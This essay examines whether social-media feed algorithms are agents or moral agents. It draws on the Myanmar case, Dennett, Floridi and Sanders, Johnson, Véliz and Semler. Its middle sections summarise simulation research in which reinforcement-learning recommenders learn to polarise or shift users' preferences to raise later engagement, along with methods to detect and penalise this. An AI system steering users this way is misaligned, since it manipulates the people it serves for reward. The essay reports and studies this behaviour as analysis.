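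The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but did not change its definition of an AI system. It gave the Commission power to supervise AI embedded in very large platforms, starting from the risk assessments and audits those platforms already carry out. It also postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

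The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act, but the label still matters because the Act's prohibitions apply only to AI systems. One prohibition covers AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A trained ranker could in principle break that rule, but a chronological feed could not, however its makers used it.

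The term used for a system can also change how complex people think it is and how much they trust it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) found this in two studies of decision-making software, with about a thousand participants in total, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. The studies were not about social media feeds, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

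Whether a system is called artificial intelligence or a simple program is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Suppose a platform with 100 million posts a day uses a word list to block a slur that appears in one post in 10,000, and 40% of those posts quote the slur to report or discuss abuse. The list would block 10,000 posts a day, including 4,000 that report or discuss abuse. Bernstein and colleagues warn that word lists easily fail because of how people actually use language. X's filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which used an incomplete list of candidates, is a real example of a simple list with political effects.

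Simplicity makes some harms easier to find and correct. If a word filter removes a post, staff can tell the user which word caused it and delete that word from the list in a minute. Nobody can trace a post's low ranking to one number in a transformer. But how much a filter matters morally depends more on whom it affects and who controls it than on how simple it is. X's muted-word filter lets one reader avoid a subject, while a platform-wide list of banned words can use the same few lines of code to stop everyone from discussing it.

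## Do these systems act, or are they only tools?

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. In the years before, many Facebook posts in Myanmar had portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman invaders. People disagree about what Facebook's ranking system contributed to the violence, and about whether anything software does counts as an act.

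The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks social media algorithms can act. In a passage from *Nexus* (2024), reproduced in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he argues that Facebook's algorithms in 2016 and 2017 were "making active and fateful decisions by themselves" and resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses. He contrasts two Buddhist monks, Wirathu, who published hateful posts, and Vithuddha, who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told the mob outside that it would have to kill him too. According to Harari, the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion, but they recommended Wirathu to hundreds of thousands of people.

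In *You and the Algorithm* (2021, republished by SmartCompany), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejects the idea that machines have taken control. He compares making a feed to two partners making dinner. Users buy the ingredients when they choose friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm decides what to cook, so he calls ranking a "dynamic partnership". He adds that no editor dictates a front page for everyone, and that the systems follow rules set by people at the company.

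Clegg's comparison doesn't fit well with his last point, because a partner who decides what to cook is an agent. It also leaves out posts that users never chose, such as a video that plays automatically when another ends. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* objects that he assumes users can make free and informed choices. Clegg concedes that users don't see the algorithm at work and have little idea how to change what it selects.

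### What Facebook's system did in Myanmar

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media had played a significant role. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. The mission did not say how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that. It looked for intent in the people involved. Irving (2018), in *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, explains that the mission relied partly on a Facebook post in which the army's commander-in-chief called the "Bengali problem" an unfinished job.

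That November, Facebook (2018) published an assessment it had commissioned. Schissler quotes its statement that Facebook had become "a means" for those seeking to spread hate. Both reports describe the platform as a tool, but this only weakly supports Clegg's side, because the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked, as one of its members later told Amnesty International, and critics faulted the company's assessment for ignoring the algorithms.

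Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) did examine the algorithms, using interviews and the internal documents that Frances Haugen had leaked. It concluded that they "proactively amplified" content that incited hatred and violence against the Rohingya. Some of its evidence is specific to Myanmar:

- After riots in 2014, Facebook released stickers with a peaceful message for users to place on hateful posts. An activist involved in the campaign said the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, so the stickers spread the hatred further.
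- An aid worker who lived there in 2017 recalled that inflammatory posts came first in the feed and that angry reactions seemed to bring the most engagement. This fits the extra weight that Facebook gave to emoji reactions from that year.
- In 2020 Facebook investigated a video by Wirathu, whom it had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the views came from "chaining", in which the software plays another video automatically when one ends.

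The figure for Wirathu's video is the only measurement of the three, and it dates from three years after the atrocities. It shows what the system could do, but nobody has published a figure for how much of the hatred people saw in 2017 reached them because of ranking. A chronological feed would also have shown them a lot of it. New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* points out that hostility to the Rohingya was already mainstream there, and that the authorities often spread the misinformation themselves. Schissler adds that most analyses look only at posts vilifying the Rohingya, although other content and conduct on Facebook may also have helped cause violence.

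Harari and Clegg could agree on all of these facts, so choosing between the two descriptions requires a test of what makes something an agent. An unwanted effect is not enough to show that a system acts by itself. The stickers had an effect that neither the company nor the activists wanted, but a thermostat also does something nobody wants if a child holds a lit match under it.

### Two tests of agency

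The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. The first uses physics. The second relies on the thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act to serve those wants. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer, because they can't follow its calculations but can expect it to protect its queen.

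According to Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing them. But the attribution must add predictive power. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is does not, because anyone who knows that lecterns are heavy can already predict that it will.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A taxi driver is an agent by this definition because she will take another street if the usual one no longer leads to the station, whereas a river takes the same course whether or not it floods a village. A trained system may need retraining before it adapts, so the test has to cover the training procedure as well as the finished model.

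Both tests are permissive, and some philosophers require more for agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They think a bacterium has it because it continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. AI systems, they argue, pursue objectives that people specified in advance, so their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

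This argument has two weak points. First, evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to survive, so coming from outside the system can't disqualify a goal. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival matters to the bacterium itself, whereas nothing happens to a ranker if nobody clicks. That difference is real, but it concerns whether the system has a stake in the result more than whether it pursues that result. Second, they say that AI systems do not adapt to new contexts by themselves. This describes a language model with fixed parameters better than a ranker that engineers retrain every day on users' clicks.

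### One showing or many

The two tests give different results for two kinds of recommender that look alike on a screen. If s stands for the user's current state, including tastes, opinions and mood, a trained engagement ranker picks the post a with the highest expected reward r from one showing:

E[r | s, a]

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning aims for the highest expected total over many showings:

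E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The number γ discounts later rewards, as the 90% did in the earlier example of the two videos. In this formula, the user's state at the second showing depends partly on what she saw at the first. If changing her tastes would bring more reward later, choices that change them score well, and the training procedure can find those choices by trial and error without anyone programming it to change her.

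Suppose a woman with varied interests clicks on half of the varied posts she is shown. She clicks on only 40% of one-sided political posts at first, but after three of them she becomes absorbed in the quarrel and clicks on 70%. Ignoring γ, ten varied posts bring an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, and ten political posts bring 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.7 = 6.1. A ranker that maximizes clicks one showing at a time always picks the varied post, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A ranker that maximizes clicks over all ten showings can learn to show political posts first, even though they bring fewer clicks until she has changed.

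The system gains because she has become more predictable. Someone who might want football, recipes or news is harder to choose posts for than someone who reliably wants one thing. The gain also depends on the length of the period. Over four showings, changing her would lose clicks, because the political posts would bring 1.9 and the varied ones 2.

A single-showing ranker can still change people. If the woman had clicked on 55% of political posts from the start, the ranker would have shown her politics and she would have become just as absorbed. Her change would be a side effect that played no part in why the ranker chose those posts. This matters for whether the ranker is an agent that aims to change her, but the harm to her would be the same.

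### Simulated recommenders that change their users

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how software built to maximise only its next reward could start acting to increase later ones. They designed a simple test with two actions, one of which gives more reward now but lowers the next reward. A system that maximises only the immediate reward should always choose that action. Some learners did so until the researchers added an outer training loop, which ran several copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with altered versions of the best. The loop compared results over a longer period, so it favoured copies whose earlier choices had raised their later rewards. In a simulation of content recommendation, the same kind of loop made the users change more.

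The researchers also tested rotating the learners among different environments as a remedy. A learner that has changed one group of users then moves on to another and doesn't benefit from the change.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, studies recommenders that plan over many steps. The paper defines "user tampering" as influencing a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a strategy to increase later engagement. In a simulation of political content, a standard reinforcement learning method consistently learned to polarise users early and then recommend posts that suited their new opinions.

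Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect such a strategy before release. They trained a model on records of simulated users to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a range considered safe, such as one based on how preferences would develop without deliberate steering. With this penalty, the recommenders avoided the manipulative strategies and still produced engagement. But someone has to choose the safe range, and that choice is a value judgement about acceptable ways to change a person.

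All three results come from simulations. They show that the incentive exists and that ordinary training methods can exploit it when users are easy enough to influence. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change, the results can't show that real people are that easy to influence.

### What real platforms add

YouTube has used reinforcement learning for recommendations since at least 2019, when Minmin Chen and colleagues described its system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. The system counted rewards over four to ten hours. Training on such rewards can favor a series of recommendations that works well over an evening, but is unlikely to favor changing someone's politics over months. Other systems may use longer periods.

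In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists and kept seeing their posts afterwards. This shows that a live feed can change its users, but not that the ranker chose posts in order to change them. A platform could test this by running the same recommender with rewards counted over an hour for one group and over several months for another, and checking whether the second group's tastes narrowed more.

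X's published formula also shows that a ranker can favour lasting changes without planning for them. In August 2026 it included a weight of 4, added by people at X, on the chance that a viewer would follow the author. A follow alters what someone sees for months, so the formula rewards a lasting change in the user even though it scores only one showing.

Companies' experiments may work like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Suppose a platform tries two sets of weights on random groups for two months and keeps the set that makes people use the app more. If one set happens to make people more dependent on the app, the platform will probably keep it, although neither ranker's calculations extend beyond the next post and no engineer wants dependent users. The ranker alone would not be aiming at dependence, but the ranker and the company's testing process together would behave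 much as if they were.

### Steering without a plan

Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman count recommenders as agents whether or not the systems plan far ahead. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), they describe software that has goals, makes decisions, learns from experience and receives a reward that depends on what a user does. The software can increase this reward by steering the user, and the reward may or may not match what is good for that person.

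They distinguish several ways software can steer users. It can trade, by offering something the user wants in return for attention. It can deceive, as when a misleading preview image gets a click. It can nudge, by making one option easier than the others, or coerce, by leaving the user no acceptable alternative. Repeated interaction can also have effects beyond the single choice, such as compulsive use or changed beliefs.

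This account explains why it can be useful to call a ranker an agent. A designer who sees the feed as a passive list will look for faults in the posts, while one who sees it as steering users will ask what it gains when they act against their own interests. But words like "deceive" normally imply an intent to mislead, and the account applies them to software that may have no concept of belief.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who sees photo after photo of friends at parties on a social media site and grows dissatisfied with her own evenings. The site then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, which she buys. Its algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. Many people would call this manipulation, but standard philosophical accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have a certain intention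 or attitude.

Graff finds nobody who clearly has the relevant intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and a company's public statements are too carefully managed to be good evidence of its intentions. Each employee may honestly deny having intended or foreseen the result. He thinks the question of whether an algorithm has intentions is too controversial to base a case for regulation on.

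Dropping the requirement altogether would count too much as manipulation. If Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she is feeling low, but doesn't know how she feels, he isn't taking advantage of her mood. Graff considers a proposal by Jessica Pepp and colleagues (2022) that distinguishes Brandon's invitation from the site's feed without mentioning minds. On their account, a behaviour manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in that way is part of why it occurs. Brandon would have sent the same message if Alice had been cheerful, whereas the site arranged her feed as it did because such arrangements produce clicks.

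Graff thinks this is a good start, but he objects that the output of a complex neural network often can't be explained. He proposes instead that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He considers this a form of negligence. He takes no position on whether such influence is also manipulation, but his argument shows that critics can object to a feed's influence without first proving an intention.

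His objection to Pepp and colleagues may be too strong, because a choice can often be explained without examining the network's internals. In the earlier example, the taunt aimed at cyclists outranked the kitchen photo because of its predicted replies, so its tendency to provoke people helps explain its rank. Under the same test, a slow shift in a reader's opinions would not count as manipulation if the ranking depended only on the reader's predicted next response, because the shift would have played no part in the choice.

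### The six systems

The table applies the two tests to the example systems, and adds whether each could earn more reward by changing its users.

| System | Does treating it as having goals help to predict it? | Would it choose differently if its choices had different effects? | Can it gain by changing users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No, the rule predicts it perfectly | No | No |
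| List of banned words | No | No | No |
| Database of illegal images | No | No | No |
| Hate-speech classifier | Very little | No, it estimates the same probability whatever removal leads to | No |
| Trained engagement ranker | Somewhat, but only for the next response | Yes, after retraining, if the immediate response changes | Not by design, but testing can select for it |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, including for effects on later responses | Yes, within the period it counts |

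The classifier shows that learning from data isn't enough to make a system an agent. If removing posts about a protest started a riot, the classifier would give the next such post the same score, because its training rewards only agreement with human labels. If staff retrained it on new labels, they would be the ones responding to the riot.

The engagement ranker is harder to classify. Someone who knows only that it seeks replies can predict many of its choices, but someone who knows its weights and predictions can do better. The intentional stance can even mislead, because a person who wanted a user's attention might show her something duller today to keep her interested tomorrow, and a ranker that considers only one showing at a time never does this. If it is an agent at all, it is one only with respect to the next response. The case for calling the reinforcement learner an agent is stronger,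 since its choices over many steps are hard to understand without knowing what goal they serve.

Facebook's main feed in 2017 ranked posts mostly by predicted responses, so it belongs with the engagement rankers. Harari is right that it was unlike a printing press, which doesn't select texts by how readers will react. But it also differed from an editor, who could change her front page because she learned it was inciting murder. Facebook's ranker could move Wirathu's posts down only if readers responded to them less or if people changed the formula, the training or the rules. Harari writes that the algorithms could have chosen sermons on compassion, which is true of the software only in the sense that it would have ranked the sermons first if they had drawn more engagement. The people who ran it could have promoted the sermons regardless of engagement.

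## Do these systems meet the conditions for moral agency?

An agent need not be a moral agent. A dog that steals food and a toddler who hits another child to get a toy both act towards a goal, but few people think either does wrong in the way an adult would. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning could be an agent of this limited kind. Philosophers disagree about what else it would need to be a moral agent. Some require only that its actions can cause good or harm. Others require that it can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does, and some of them think only a being with feelings could meet those conditions.

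### Morality without a mind

Philosophers have traditionally separated moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, described some harms from autonomous software as a hybrid of the two. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, went on to argue that some software is itself a moral agent. Their argument has five steps:

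1. Whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features one observes.
2. It counts as an agent if those features show that it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
3. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil.
4. Some software meets these conditions.
5. So some software is a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

They call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. An owner, a mechanic and an insurer may describe the same car using entirely different facts, because each uses a different level of abstraction.

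The three criteria have technical meanings. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An earthquake has large effects, but it isn't adaptable because its interactions don't change those rules.

Suppose a hospital camera records two carers, H and W, who monitor patients, adjust the room temperature and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a person and the other is software, but the recording doesn't show which. Floridi and Sanders think that anyone who can't tell them apart from the recording should count both as moral agents. A critic can answer that the recording may leave out a difference that matters for moral agency.

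### Three views of a matchbox machine

The choice of level matters most for adaptability. Floridi and Sanders explain this with Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw, the operator doubles them, and after a win, the operator quadruples them.

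Suppose a box holds two beads for each of three squares, so Menace has a one-in-three chance of choosing the corner. If it plays the corner and loses, one of the five remaining beads is for the corner, and the chance falls to 20%. If it wins, five of the nine beads are for the corner, and the chance rises to 56%. After enough games, Menace never loses.

The table compares three ways of observing Menace with three ways of observing a trained feed ranker.

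| What the observer can see | Menace | A feed ranker | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use | A single game | One screen of posts | No |
| Many uses, but not the mechanism | It loses less and less often | It shows more of what the user responds to | Yes |
| The whole mechanism | A fixed rule for adding and removing beads | A fixed procedure for adjusting the model's parameters | No |

Menace is therefore an agent only at the middle level. Floridi and Sanders consider that level appropriate for commercial software, because its users can't read the code. They say the same of a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

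This view has the odd consequence that X's feed ranker would be an agent to a user who only watches it but a mere rule-follower to an engineer who can inspect all of it. X could therefore make the ranker less of an agent by publishing more of its code, without changing how it works.

Floridi and Sanders (2004) respond to the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* by arguing that some levels of abstraction are better than others, since people can compare them by how informative they are and how well they explain the data. But the engineer's view of a ranker is more informative than the user's, and at that level the ranker isn't an agent.

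A better defence is that the same objection could apply to people. If scientists could one day describe a brain as a set of states and fixed rules for changing them, a person would also seem to lack adaptability at that level. Most people would not conclude that nobody had ever been a moral agent. So knowing the mechanism isn't enough to rule out agency, and the most detailed level isn't automatically the right one for moral questions. This defence leaves open whether the ranker is a moral agent, but it doesn't show that the user's level is the right one.

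### Good and evil as a threshold

For software, Floridi and Sanders turn moral evaluation into a calculation. An agent is morally good if a chosen function of the observable features never exceeds an agreed limit, which they call the tolerance:

f(observable features) ≤ tolerance

For the email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. A hate-speech classifier that staff regularly retrain on corrected mistakes works in much the same way. Suppose it checks a million comments and removes 10,000, including 1,500 innocent ones, but misses 3,000 violations. It has made 4,500 mistakes, or 0.45% of all comments, so with a tolerance of 1% it counts as morally good.

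But people could reasonably choose another function, such as the share of removals that are wrong. That share is 15%, so with the same tolerance the classifier counts as evil. Floridi and Sanders accept that people have to use ethical judgement to set the tolerance, and people also have to choose what to measure. The calculation applies a moral standard to the classifier without requiring the classifier to understand that standard.

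### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders reply to the objections that software has no goals, intentions or freedom. They point out that software can behave in a goal-directed way, so adding goals to the criteria would not exclude it. They argue that intentions matter only later, when people ask who deserves blame, and that nobody can observe another's intentions directly. They also think an adaptable system has enough freedom because it could have acted differently, but this is a weak sense of freedom, since a die could also have landed differently.

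Floridi and Sanders take the objection that software lacks responsibility more seriously, and they concede that blaming software would be ridiculous. They answer by separating responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the right kind of intention. They consider Oedipus accountable but not responsible for killing his father, because he tried not to do it. They say the same of a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life while playing what it sees as a game.

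The dog is a better example than Oedipus. Oedipus was capable of responsibility but had an excuse on this occasion, so his case can't show that something without that capacity, such as a ranker, is a moral agent.

On this view, people can modify, disconnect or delete harmful software instead of punishing it, much as antivirus programs repair, quarantine or delete infected files. Floridi and Sanders compare this to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. The comparison weakens their argument, because people raise the banks without considering the river a moral agent. A platform can likewise fix a harmful ranker without deciding whether the ranker is a moral agent.

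### Does the definition admit too much?

Floridi and Sanders also discuss SmartPaint, which changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to crack the structure it covers. They count it as an agent at a level of description that includes the vibrations but not how the paint works. If its warning keeps a bridge from collapsing on a train, the paint has caused moral good, so it is a moral agent by their definition. They could accept this, since they would only be calling the paint a source of good, but "moral agent" would then mean much less than it normally does.

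A word filter raises a similar problem. Suppose staff read users' complaints every night and add new words to the list. Someone who sees only which posts disappear will see a filter that changes its rules in response to events, just as a learning classifier does. One could include the staff in the system, since Floridi and Sanders count organisations as agents, but then the staff would be doing the adapting rather than the filter.

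In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's. They imagine a program whose behaviour depends on a table of instructions. If the program can't change its table, they argue, then from the designer's view it isn't a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer keeps responsibility even if the program can rewrite the table. X's ranker combines the two cases, since training changes its network but not the weights that people set.

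Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets a higher standard but doesn't require a robot to be a person. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. We must be unable to make sense of its behaviour without attributing to it an intention to do good or harm. It must also behave as if it understood a responsibility to others. X's ranker fails the second condition, because we can explain why it promotes an insult from its predictions and weights, without assuming ill will.

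### Johnson's moral entities

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities but not, by themselves, moral agents. She starts from conditions that philosophers commonly place on action:

- The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act.
- The agent does something outwardly.
- The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
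- The behaviour has an effect.
- The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks computers easily meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. When a ranker promotes an insult, its internal calculations cause an outward change on a screen, which can hurt someone. But she holds that computers have no mental states. Even if people could describe them as having beliefs and desires, she argues, they would still lack an intending to act, because that comes from an agent's freedom. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she calls intending to act "the locus of freedom" because it explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can behave differently.

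She also thinks a computer differs from a river because people design and deploy it for a purpose. She therefore wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. If a taunt spreads on X, this would mean examining the people who gave replies a high weight, the ranker that applied that weight, and the users who wrote the taunt and replied to it.

Johnson answers the method of abstraction in the same way. She accepts that a level of abstraction that leaves out designers and users may be useful for some purposes, but considers it irrelevant to moral agency because computers exist and have meaning only within human practices. One could object that people also depend on others to raise and educate them, and still become moral agents. Dependence can't be decisive by itself, so her argument rests largely on freedom. Philosophers who think a person whose actions are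 fully determined can still act freely will want to know why a machine could not.

### Véliz's moral zombies

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves identically but has no experiences. It screams when it touches a hot stove, but it feels no pain. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. She considers algorithms to be something like zombies in a limited respect. They take over some human decisions, such as which job applicants to interview, without feeling anything. She argues roughly as follows:

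1. A moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible.
2. Autonomy and responsibility of this kind require an understanding of moral reasons.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain or pleasure.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Much of the confusion about whether these systems are moral agents comes from the word "autonomous." The philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished eight senses of the word, including independence from others' help and being true to oneself. Véliz finds only two of them relevant to moral agency, governing oneself and responding to reasons. Software that runs without supervision is autonomous in an engineer's sense, but a tornado also runs without supervision and is not a moral agent.

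One of her examples concerns targeted advertising. Some for-profit colleges in the United States sell expensive degrees that don't help people find work. They use algorithms to target people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A person doing this job could decide it was wrong and resign, but the algorithm can't assess its objective or adopt another.

Véliz also rejects the separation of accountability from responsibility. She thinks that identifying a moral agent as the source of an act already treats it as a proper target of praise or blame. She worries that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape blame and become more reckless. Floridi and Sanders think their distinction is useful because it would let people stop looking for a guilty individual when none exists. These possible effects bear on whether it is wise to call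 an algorithm a moral agent, but they can't show whether it is one.

### Can something that feels nothing understand harm?

As applied to feeds, the argument's least disputed claim is that algorithms feel nothing. Véliz can't prove this, but she notes that she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either. People disagree more about whether moral understanding requires feeling.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that moral agency may not require consciousness. It sets a much higher standard than Floridi and Sanders do, requiring a moral agent to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. The question is whether an entity could do all this without any conscious experience.

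In discussing intention, Semler points out that people hold most of their beliefs without feeling anything. Someone can know that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without any sensation. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard doesn't have to feel like anything either.

Pain is a harder case, because part of the concept is how pain feels. Semler replies that people also think about pain from the outside. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is usually wrong. It could use this knowledge to work out what it ought to do. People do something similar when they conclude that hurting an octopus is wrong, although nobody knows what an octopus's pain feels like.

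Véliz anticipates part of this reply. She requires only that people have some experience of pleasure and pain, not that they have had the same experience as the person they might hurt. She accepts, for example, that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The octopus example doesn't refute this, because the people in it have all felt pain.

Semler replies that a little experience may not provide the understanding Véliz expects from it. Someone who has been sad may still fail to understand severe depression, and may offend a depressed person by claiming to understand it. Learning about the other person's condition is what helps, and a being without feelings could do that too. But this example shows only that ordinary sadness isn't enough to understand depression, not that someone who had never felt bad could understand it. Semler admits that the argument is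 partly speculative, because nobody knows of a being that has moral understanding without consciousness.

Both sides also cite psychopaths. Véliz says they are not full moral agents because they don't feel guilt or compassion, even though they are intelligent and can discuss moral arguments. Semler suggests that they could be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem could be poor control over their behaviour. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so they are weak evidence for either view.

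A different objection is that many people hold companies and states morally responsible, yet a company has no feelings of its own. If a company can be a moral agent, then feeling isn't necessary for moral agency. Véliz could reply that a company's members have feelings and supply the understanding. This has some force, but a group's decisions don't always match those of its members. Suppose a panel of three moderators removes a post if a majority thinks it insults a group and a majority thinks it has no news value. One member accepts both points, another accepts only that it is an insult, and the third accepts only that it lacks news value. Each point has a two-to-one majority, so the panel removes the post, although two members would have left it up.

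The panel's decision is therefore more than the sum of its members' decisions. The case shows that an agent doesn't have to be the same as the beings who understand the reasons, so a ranker and its engineers might form an agent together. But it doesn't show that a system with no feeling anywhere in it could be a moral agent, because people who can feel still judged each point.

### A reason or a number?

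Véliz and Semler agree that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's groceries. The woman's tired arms give a person a reason to help, but Véliz thinks they only trigger an instruction in the robot. For a system without feelings, she writes, "'values' will be items on a list", perhaps with a number for the importance of each. X's table of weights is close to such a list.

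Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home, which would injure a bystander, or a longer one, which would injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short route, and control his decision, so that he would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different.

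X's August 2026 weight of −234 for a predicted report looks a little like the weight a person gives to a moral reason, since people often report harmful posts. One can test this resemblance by changing the moral reason while keeping the predicted probability fixed, and then changing the probability while keeping the reason fixed. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post | Chance of a report | Effect on the score |
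|---|---|---|
| A threat against a shopkeeper | 0.002 | −0.468 |
| A harmless joke by an unpopular footballer | 0.002 | −0.468 |
| The same threat, shown to someone who hates the shopkeeper | 0.00001 | −0.00234 |

The formula demotes the threat and the joke equally, although only the threat gives a moral reason for demotion. The penalty almost disappears when the same threat is shown to someone likely to approve of it, even though that viewer may be the one most likely to act on it. The penalty depends on the probability that the viewer will react negatively, though a separate filter might catch the threat.

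The ranker therefore isn't a moral agent even on Semler's account, which doesn't require feelings. It detects something that often accompanies harm, but it doesn't identify the harm or treat it as a reason. Its output changes when its prediction changes, but that doesn't show that it responds to reasons, since a thermostat's output also changes with the temperature.

The people who chose −234 may have responded to a reason, such as the harm that abusive posts do, but the number also reflects how rarely people report posts. A ranker can apply a moral judgement without making one, much as a speed limiter in a lorry applies a judgement about safety.

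Software that reads posts comes closer to meeting the conditions for moral agency. A language model acting as a moderator could distinguish a threat from a joke and explain why the threat is worse. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That is still true of an algorithm that computes a weighted sum, but a language model can change its answer when someone gives it a better argument. Véliz could reply that the model still follows instructions and cares about nothing. Semler would want more evidence than a few good uses of moral words, such as signs that the model applies moral concepts correctly in unfamiliar cases and can explain how the reasons bear on each other.

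### Moor's four classes

The philosopher James Moor offered a classification that avoids a single yes or no. Véliz describes it as a dominant way of sorting the possibilities:

- Ethical-impact agents have effects that matter morally. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races are Moor's example, because they replaced children.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is a simple case.
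- Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them.
- Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

All six example systems have an ethical impact. The database of illegal images is also an implicit ethical agent, because people built it to stop the spread of child abuse images. The list of banned words and the hate-speech classifier are implicit ethical agents too. X's ranker is a mixed case, because its formula penalises posts that people are likely to report but gives no weight to harm to people outside the app.

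None of the six is an explicit ethical agent. The system of value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested comes closer, but users weigh the values themselves, and the system doesn't determine what to do when those values conflict.

Véliz thinks explicit and full ethical agents are the same class, because only a being that feels could identify moral problems and respond to them properly. If Semler is right, a system could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one, because it could act for moral reasons without being conscious. Moor's "agents" include things that many philosophers would call tools, so placing a feed in one of his lower classes doesn't make it a moral agent in the ordinary sense.

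### Between a tool and a moral agent

Several philosophers deny that feeds are moral agents but think they are more than tools. Brey describes moral agents as beings that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected to follow moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. He uses "moral factor" for anything else that affects moral outcomes. His structural ethics looks at how each part of a whole network of people and things contributes to the result. The weight X's algorithm gives to replies would be a moral factor in the spread of insults, and so would a screen that shows the reply button but hides the "not interested" button.

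This approach is useful in practice because an engineer can look for the part that does the most harm without settling what agency is. It is less useful for assigning blame, since a network can contain many factors whose combined effect nobody knew. Brey accepts that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of human agents.

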